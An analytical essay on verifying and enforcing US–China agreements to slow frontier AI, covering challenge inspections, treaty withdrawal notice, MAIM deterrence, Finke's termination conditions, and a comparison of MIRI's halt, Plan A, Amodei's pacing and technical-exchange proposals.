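Consultation needs a deadline. Washington and Moscow argued about the 9M729 missile for more than five years before the United States gave notice to leave the INF Treaty. If each of the first three steps took two weeks, the parties would spend six weeks on them, which is longer than the 36 days a data centre the size of Huawei's Horinger site needs to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

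In a challenge inspection, one party names a suspicious site and the other has to admit inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets deadlines for these visits in hours and days. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser looks foolish if inspectors find nothing.

Without rules agreed beforehand, access takes much longer. In August 1998, reports emerged that American intelligence suspected a secret nuclear site inside a North Korean mountain at Kumchang-ri. American inspectors entered the site the following May, after months of bargaining that also involved food aid, and found a large, empty tunnel complex. The visit cleared North Korea of that charge, but a nine-month delay would be long enough to complete nearly all of the 290-day run on 10,000 hidden chips.

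Resuming development can be a strong threat against a small secret project. Suppose a country begins that 290-day run and its rival finds out on day 100. The rival takes 60 days to restart a data centre as large as Horinger, then 36 days to complete a run of the same size. It finishes on day 196, about three months before the cheating country. It can do this only if it has kept its chips. A government that agreed to stop because it feared an accident would also find the threat painful to carry out.

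A temporary hold could be more useful than any of these. The accused party would switch off the suspect chips until inspectors had looked at them. At the false-alarm rate above, a complying site would face a hold about once every 20 months. If each hold lasted three days, the site would lose about 0.5% of its computing time. The hold should start automatically, like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, so that nobody can block it. A hold would not help with a site that inspectors could not find.

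A party might also make accusations it does not believe, to see inside a laboratory or slow a competitor down. The agreement could limit each side to a few challenges a year and grant extra computing time to a party whose site turns out to be in compliance.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Some analysts would rely on coercion from the start. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival use superintelligence to become dominant. They expect states to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

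A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. To make this less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain what would provoke each step, to build data centres far from cities and to accept inspections. Their clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems carry out AI research without people.

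MAIM's main attraction is that it needs no treaty, but it does need each side to know what the other is doing. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that the argument is circular, because states are supposed to gain inspections by threatening sabotage but need inspections to know when to threaten it. MIRI also doubts that anyone could identify when the trigger is met, because AI takes over research gradually.

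Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a threat can work without a precise trigger. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that threshold lies. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a country notices when its power grid fails but may not notice automated research inside a company's computers. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could put only wide bounds on how much progress there had sped up, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

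Critics also doubt that sabotage would achieve enough. MIRI notes that developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy, and that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, observe that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. If a government values success at 100 and would lose 10 if saboteurs ruined its project, it will stop only if it thinks sabotage has more than a 91% chance of working.

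Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM is useful even if it does not stop a determined state, because the state would have to spend money on protection instead of research and its refusal to negotiate would show its intentions. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if such protection made projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

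The worst case is an attack made in error. With the monitors described above, a state that attacked after a single alarm would hit an innocent project almost three times out of four. Hendrycks and Khoja say that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is fair, but a state that has prepared an attack and announced what would provoke it can more easily order one on bad evidence.

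Both sides of this argument want more verification. MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier triggers may be necessary, and they describe deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements. Two contributors to the RAND commentary have also proposed ways to reduce the temptation to strike. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also centres on resilience.

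*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials hold an exercise to test when and how to block a Chinese project to build human-level AI. Chinese planners would have at least as much reason to hold a similar exercise about an American project.

### Leaving with notice

Most arms treaties let a party withdraw if it warns the others first.

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
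| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Six months | The United States left in 2019 |
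| New START (2010) | Three months | Nobody withdrew, but Russia suspended its participation |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months, or longer for a party at war | Nobody has withdrawn |

Under the nuclear treaties in the table, a party may leave only if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The party judges this for itself, so in practice it only has to explain its decision and wait before leaving. Even a treaty with no end date can collapse after a party withdraws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, notes that after the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia announced in 2025 that it would no longer abide by it either.

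North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was resuming the withdrawal and had only that one day left to serve. Many states do not accept that it ever left lawfully. An AI agreement should say that a party that suspends its withdrawal must restart the notice period if it later decides to leave.

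Notice matters more for AI than for missiles because breakout can be much quicker. The other parties' warning time is the notice period plus the time the leaver then needs to gain an advantage. Rebuilding a missile force takes years, so six months' notice adds little. But Horinger would need only 36 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations, and Colossus 2, which is about 14 times as large, could in principle do it in two and a half days. If the other side needed six months to restart its own programme, nearly all of that time would have to come from the notice period. Inspectors would also have to stay until that period ended, or the leaver could start early.

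### How Finke would end an agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how arms and environmental treaties end. None of the treaties surveyed states the conditions under which the parties would consider its purpose achieved and end it entirely. They mainly explain how a dissatisfied party can leave.

Finke then rated the conditions that an agreement capping training compute could use for raising the cap. In the ratings below, accuracy means how well a condition shows that the danger has fallen, and sovereignty means how free each state remains to change its mind. Finke also rated how far past treaties supported each option.

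| Condition | Accuracy | Easy to verify | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
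| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for lifting the limits, but nobody yet knows how to define it. Finke therefore recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society. If the parties had not accepted the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

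Finke's model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed what to restrict. Finke reverses that order for AI because AI develops much faster. The limits would start at once, and the parties would leave only the conditions for lifting them to be settled later.

Finke would let a party leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up, and would include no withdrawal clause if there were no such country. Four months is roughly the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data centre, so the notice period gives members time to respond to an outsider, but it gives them little protection from a member that already has its data centres and only needs to switch them on.

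A five-year term would also be awkward for a compute cap. If training efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a training run at the cap by the end of the term would achieve what takes nearly 8,000 times as much compute today. Finke acknowledges that a cap would not pause AI development, but at that rate the new organisation would have to spend its first years lowering the cap, long before it could consider raising it.

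### Who decides that limits may end

An expert council could judge whether AI had become safe enough to lift the limits, but governments might weigh the risks differently and would resent being overruled. Finke therefore leaves the final decision to the parties. The default rule then matters a great deal. Suppose two parties each have an 80% chance of wanting to keep the limits when the term ends, and decide independently. If the limits lapse unless both parties renew them, the limits have a 64% chance of surviving. If they continue unless both parties agree to lift them, the chance is 96%. The second rule looks safer, but it could trap a party that badly wanted to leave, and such a party is more likely to cheat.

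Outsiders would also try to influence the decision. Finke expects companies to try to meet whatever conditions the parties write, regardless of what those conditions are for. Opponents of AI could stage incidents to keep the limits in place. If developers expect the limits to end after a fixed term, they can spend the last year preparing to race.

After a freeze ends, the parties might race from closer positions than before, because China could build more chips during the freeze while knowledge of American methods spread. A leading party that is seven months ahead can spend three months testing a model and keep its lead, but one that is two months ahead cannot. Rivals that are nearly level, however, have less reason to think they can win outright, so they might renew the agreement more readily. The leading party would probably find little reassurance in this and ask for a short freeze.

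Raising the limits gradually would make the restart less abrupt. If a country's stock of chips tripled each year during a two-year freeze, it could devote nine times as much compute to a single run on the day the freeze ended. If the parties instead doubled the cap every three months, it would take about a year to reach that level, and they could test the newest models before each increase.

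## How do the staged plans proposed for AI compare?

Four proposals for restraining AI in stages begin with similar small steps but end very differently. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt that could last decades. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's delay, wants a pause followed by slow development in public until 2040. Dario Amodei wants democracies to slow down together and seek China's cooperation. Several think tanks want the United States and China to exchange technical knowledge without setting limits for now.

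### MIRI's halt

MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until researchers know how to do it safely. In November 2025 it published a draft agreement with fifteen articles, but it does not expect governments to sign it straight away. MIRI's *Summary* describes steps they might take first.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
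| --- | --- |
| Early promises | Pledge not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, track chips and research at home, share limited information |
| Regular contact | Connect senior officials by secure channels, disclose the hardware and capabilities of important systems, announce major training runs beforehand |
| Negotiation | Work out verifiable limits and test verification methods together |
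| Agreement | Accept binding limits on training and research, and bring in other countries |

The dialogue and incident channel that the two governments promised in September 2026 cover a small part of the regular contact MIRI proposes. The summary contains no conditions for moving from one stage to the next, so negotiators would have to write them.

The final agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and a new technical body could pause them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move into a monitored building.

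At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, a cluster at the 16-chip limit would take 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small unmonitored cluster could therefore evade the approval rule, but would need years to complete a banned run.

The ban is strict by today's standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit. But if training methods keep becoming six times as efficient every year, a run at the limit will match one four times as large after about nine months. MIRI therefore also wants to restrict research into more efficient chips and into training methods that greatly raise capability or reduce the compute needed. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, and MIRI would rely on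 interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor it.

An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by unanimous vote. China would have the same veto as the United States despite starting behind, and MIRI openly accepts that the United States would give up its lead.

Other countries would have to join eventually. MIRI estimates that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in six months, and that if China and the United States both paused, somebody else might catch up in a couple of years. Members would offer newcomers security and access to AI for permitted uses. They would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join, and might impose sanctions on them.

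As a last resort, a member could launch a cyber or military attack on a facility that was developing superintelligence. The member would have to explain its reasons publicly, and the council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. A country outside the agreement would not have admitted inspectors, so members might have to act on intelligence alone, which would make a mistaken attack more likely.

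Many people doubt that governments would accept such an agreement. MIRI answers that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a surge of public support creates it. Some public support already exists. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. But people who want slower progress may not want a ban on models more than a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1.

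The stronger objection, I think, comes from people who favour slow development over a halt. They argue that some government would probably leave within 30 years, and that the world would then be back in a race, knowing little more about how to make AI safe, because the research bans would have slowed safety work too. MIRI's draft does allow the technical body to authorise specialised training runs for safety research, and the council could relax the limits if the evidence changed.

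The draft also requires a withdrawing party to give 12 months' notice and to cooperate while the other parties make sure it cannot pursue superintelligence. A government that withdraws in order to race toward superintelligence has little reason to cooperate.

### Plan A and its fallback

*AI 2040* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, describes a world in which the group's preferred policy, Plan A, succeeds. It recommends the policy but does not predict that governments will adopt it. The dates below come from ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese article on the scenario.

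| Date | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China pause development of new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–35 | AI gets no better than top human experts but spreads through the economy |
| 2035–39 | The ceiling stays while researchers learn to train honest AI and to verify that it is safe |
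| From 2040 | The consortium relaxes the limits and allows superintelligence |

In the scenario, a series of alarming events persuades the US government that it has lost control of the situation, but analysts warn that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. A project contributor describes this part of the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

Governments might find Plan A easier to accept than MIRI's halt because they would keep most of the economic benefits. In the scenario, by 2035 AI does about 85% of all work and each American receives a dividend of about $1 million a year. Those numbers are very speculative, but even a small fraction of those gains would give a government a reason to stay in the deal.

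Plan A deals with unequal positions by making all AI research public, so that dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier. China would no longer have to accept second place. The United States would give up its lead, and American companies would give up their most valuable secrets.

One proposed deterrent to cheating is "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side would put its newest computers where the other could destroy them, so a government that broke the deal would lose the machines it needed to win a race. This resembles MAIM, the standoff in which rivals threaten to sabotage each other's projects, but here both governments deliberately make themselves vulnerable, so neither has to search for targets. The arrangement would not cover hidden computers, though, and destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere.

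A reader of the newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, asked how fast a party that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. If it would take only a few days, the other side would have to decide almost at once to destroy the computers, on whatever evidence it had.

Lifland, a co-author, recommends that the United States pause development. Plan B is the fallback if China then refuses a deal, which could be either Plan A or "Plan S", his name for an agreement like MIRI's. Under Plan B, the United States would resume development slowly and try to slow China down to gain more time. That prospect could encourage China to sign, but like any threat to slow a rival's development, it works only if China believes that signing would end the obstruction.

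Critics of Plan A have focused more on politics than on monitoring. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan is only half a deal, because it explains how governments would see each other's computing but not how they would make decisions. This gap is serious because somebody has to decide in 2040 that AI is safe enough. If both governments must agree, either can keep the limits in place indefinitely. If the consortium decides by majority, China may never join, because it would object to the possibility of being outvoted, as one commenter on the post pointed out.

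In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects more broadly that Plan A assumes the United States acquires China's power to direct companies while China acquires America's openness to auditors. He argues that outside auditors can tell a government what is happening, but cannot give it the legal authority to act or make its promises credible.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, wrote the day after publication that the group still had "tons of uncertainty", and called for research into whether the plan was feasible. The authors also ask critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. That request is fair, but it does not supply a voting rule.

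*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance of a great future at 95% if a ten-year version of the plan is executed well. That condition matters because Friedman's objection is that governments would be unable to execute the plan well. The post also warns that a badly managed slowdown could leave the world with more computing power, which would make the race afterwards faster and more dangerous.

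### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed his plan in September 2026. He calls its aim "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping development.

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier AI company | Gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's |
| Democratic coordination | Companies and governments in democracies | Set common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress |
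| Global coordination | Democracies and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, given the difficulty of verification |

Anthropic began the evaluators' step by itself and has since let in METR. Coordination among democracies needs help from governments, partly because rival companies may break competition law if they agree to slow their products. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would require testing and set a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. It would also let the government block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic voluntarily demonstrated the same principles by delaying training.

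Amodei's proposal for China is much less detailed. He would seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backs limits on chipmaking equipment for China and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation. His outline does not specify what China would have to restrain or what it would receive in return.

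China's cooperation matters more to the plan than this suggests. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. But he would not let democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, so coordination among them could provide a year at most. Any further delay would require China to slow down too.

Critics say coordinating the democracies first would give China a reason to race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, governance cannot be limited to one coalition. It proposes starting with a United Nations process on verification.

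Amodei answers that his steps need not happen strictly in order, so talks with China could start at any time. I think the critics are right about the controls and mostly wrong about the slowdown. If American companies slowed down, China would have less to fear from falling behind, though it would also have a better chance of winning. Permanent chip controls, by contrast, give China a reason to build its own chips as fast as it can. Amodei could answer much of the objection by naming the steps that would lead Washington to ease particular controls.

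Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei answers that companies should act voluntarily while legislators prepare binding rules. Until those rules exist, the companies will choose how much to slow down.

### Exchanging knowledge without negotiating limits

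More modest proposals call for cooperation without addressing limits. MacCarthy and Schonander at the Brookings Institution favour technical exchange between the United States and China, and the Asia Society has suggested building up cooperation in layers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability growth and to prepare ways to verify an agreement. Under the IFP's proposal, countries with national AI institutes would work together on the same subjects.

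Neither government would have to slow its AI development, so even leaders who reject a slowdown could agree. The governments would still have to avoid sharing methods that would make a competitor's models more capable.

Other analysts would start with self-enforcing norms, meaning rules that no party gains by breaking alone. Keeping AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons is a plausible example, because a government that broke the rule would endanger itself. Governments can keep such a norm without inspecting each other.

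How much these norms can restrict depends on the parties' payoffs. In a stag hunt, even a limit on training could be self-enforcing once both parties expected it to hold. In a prisoner's dilemma, a norm against racing would last only if the parties could detect and respond to each other's violations, which requires the verification that this approach postpones.

Critics usually complain that technical exchange never leads to restraint. Officials can hold meetings for years and call them progress. The scientists who prepared to monitor a nuclear test ban worked for two decades before there was a treaty.

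Supporters can answer that restraint is a decision for political leaders, and that exchange lets them carry it out quickly. If the necessary instruments take two years to develop, a government that starts only after a serious accident must wait two years or accept a limit it cannot check.

This answer is convincing only if the exchange produces something a later agreement could use. A promise to test a particular sensor in one American and one Chinese data centre by a fixed date would be better evidence of this than another round of talks.

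### The plans side by side

In the table, "open" marks a point that a plan's outline leaves unsettled.

| | MIRI | Plan A | Amodei | Technical exchange |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **First step** | Joint pledge against some harmful uses | US–China deal to pause new models | Evaluators inside companies | Joint guidelines and work on verification |
| **What each party gives up** | Both: secrecy about hardware, then large training runs and some research. US: its lead | Both: new models, then secret research and AI above expert level. US: its lead | US: company secrecy, then some speed. China: open | Both: some technical knowledge |
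| **What must be verified before the next step** | Open | That AI is safe, before the limits relax | Open, and steps may overlap | Nothing |
| **Remedy for unequal positions** | Equal vetoes | Public research, so others catch up | None for China, and export controls stay | None, since there are no limits |
| **Response to a breach** | Inquiry, more monitoring, sanctions, attack as a last resort | Destruction of the other side's newest computers | Evaluators report on companies. Between states: open | Stop sharing |
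| **Exit** | 12 months' notice | Limits relax from 2040, but who decides is open | Open | Stop attending |

A government can begin before choosing among these plans, because tracking chips at home, opening a channel to the other side and testing instruments would be useful for all of them.

The plans are incompatible on what should happen to the American lead in AI. MIRI would have the United States give up its lead to secure a halt, Plan A would have it share the knowledge behind the lead, and Amodei would have it keep the lead. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would leave the lead alone until a model failed the treaty's tests, which only postpones the decision.

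### If the leading party makes a breakthrough halfway

Suppose the United States and China are following MIRI's path and have reached the negotiating stage. China has let American engineers into its largest data centres to test monitoring equipment. Neither country has accepted a limit yet. An American company then announces a training method that needs only a tenth of the compute.

The numbers below are illustrative values for each outcome.

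| Outcome | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both accept the limits | 50 | 50 |
| Both race, before the breakthrough | 35 | 30 |
| Both race, after the breakthrough | 60 | 15 |

Before the announcement, China had good reason to open its sites. If opening them revealed secrets worth 5 and gave the negotiations an 80% chance of success, China could expect 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 − 5 = 41, compared with 30 from racing. The United States could expect 47 instead of 35.

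The announcement makes racing worth 60 to the United States, which now does better by ending the talks. Racing is now worth only 15 to China, so China wants the agreement more than before. The secrets it has already revealed don't affect its choice, because it cannot get them back by leaving.

A side payment could still save the agreement. The United States needs slightly more than 10 to stay, and China could pay up to 35 and still prefer the limits to a race. With a payment of 20, the United States would get 70 and China 30. China should not pay it all at once, because the United States could then take the money and race, for a total of 80. If the payments continue only while the limits hold, the United States always gains more by staying.

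China might suspect that the United States was exaggerating the breakthrough to get a larger payment. Engineers from both countries could run the new method on a sealed computer and measure how much compute it saved without revealing how it worked. This test would not show how much the method would help in a race, so the two countries would still have some haggling to do.

The payment may also be unnecessary. If American officials thought that racing with the new method would probably end in a serious accident, they might value the race at 40 instead of 60. They would then gain by continuing the negotiations even if China paid nothing. The same breakthrough could therefore end the negotiations or make them urgent, depending on how dangerous American officials believed it was.

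While the United States was deciding, China would do better to keep its sites open and withhold its next disclosure until it learned how the United States planned to use the method. China would be tempted to close the sites, but that would recover none of the secrets, and the Americans might take it as a sign of cheating.

MIRI's draft would give China little protection at this point, because its five-day deadline for answering another party's inquiry and its 12 months' notice of withdrawal apply only once the agreement is in force. Before any sites opened, the two countries could fill this gap by promising that whichever of them made a breakthrough would not use it in a large training run for 90 days. China would have to see inside American data centres to check that the United States was keeping this promise, so both countries would have to open sites at the same stage.

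Under Plan A, the company would have to publish its method. China would also benefit, so the gap between the two countries would hardly change and both would still have reason to continue. The plan's weak point is that the company would have a strong motive to keep such a valuable method secret. Under Amodei's plan, the United States would keep the breakthrough, and China would have little reason to open its sites without first learning what it would get in return.

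If the breakthrough came after MIRI's agreement took effect, the announcement might be evidence of a violation, because the draft restricts this kind of research. The existing limits would also become far too loose, because a cluster of 16 chips could do the work of a banned training run in six months instead of five years.

The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but an emergency change lasts only 30 days unless the Executive Council, where the United States has a veto, approves it. The United States would gain more by staying in the agreement and blocking the change than by announcing its withdrawal, because withdrawal takes a year and would expose it to measures against its AI programme. China would then be bound by an agreement that no longer restrained its rival, and would have good reason to leave.

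Under a rule like the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran, an emergency threshold would stay in force until both countries voted to raise it. Neither country could then keep the advantage of a breakthrough just by refusing to vote.
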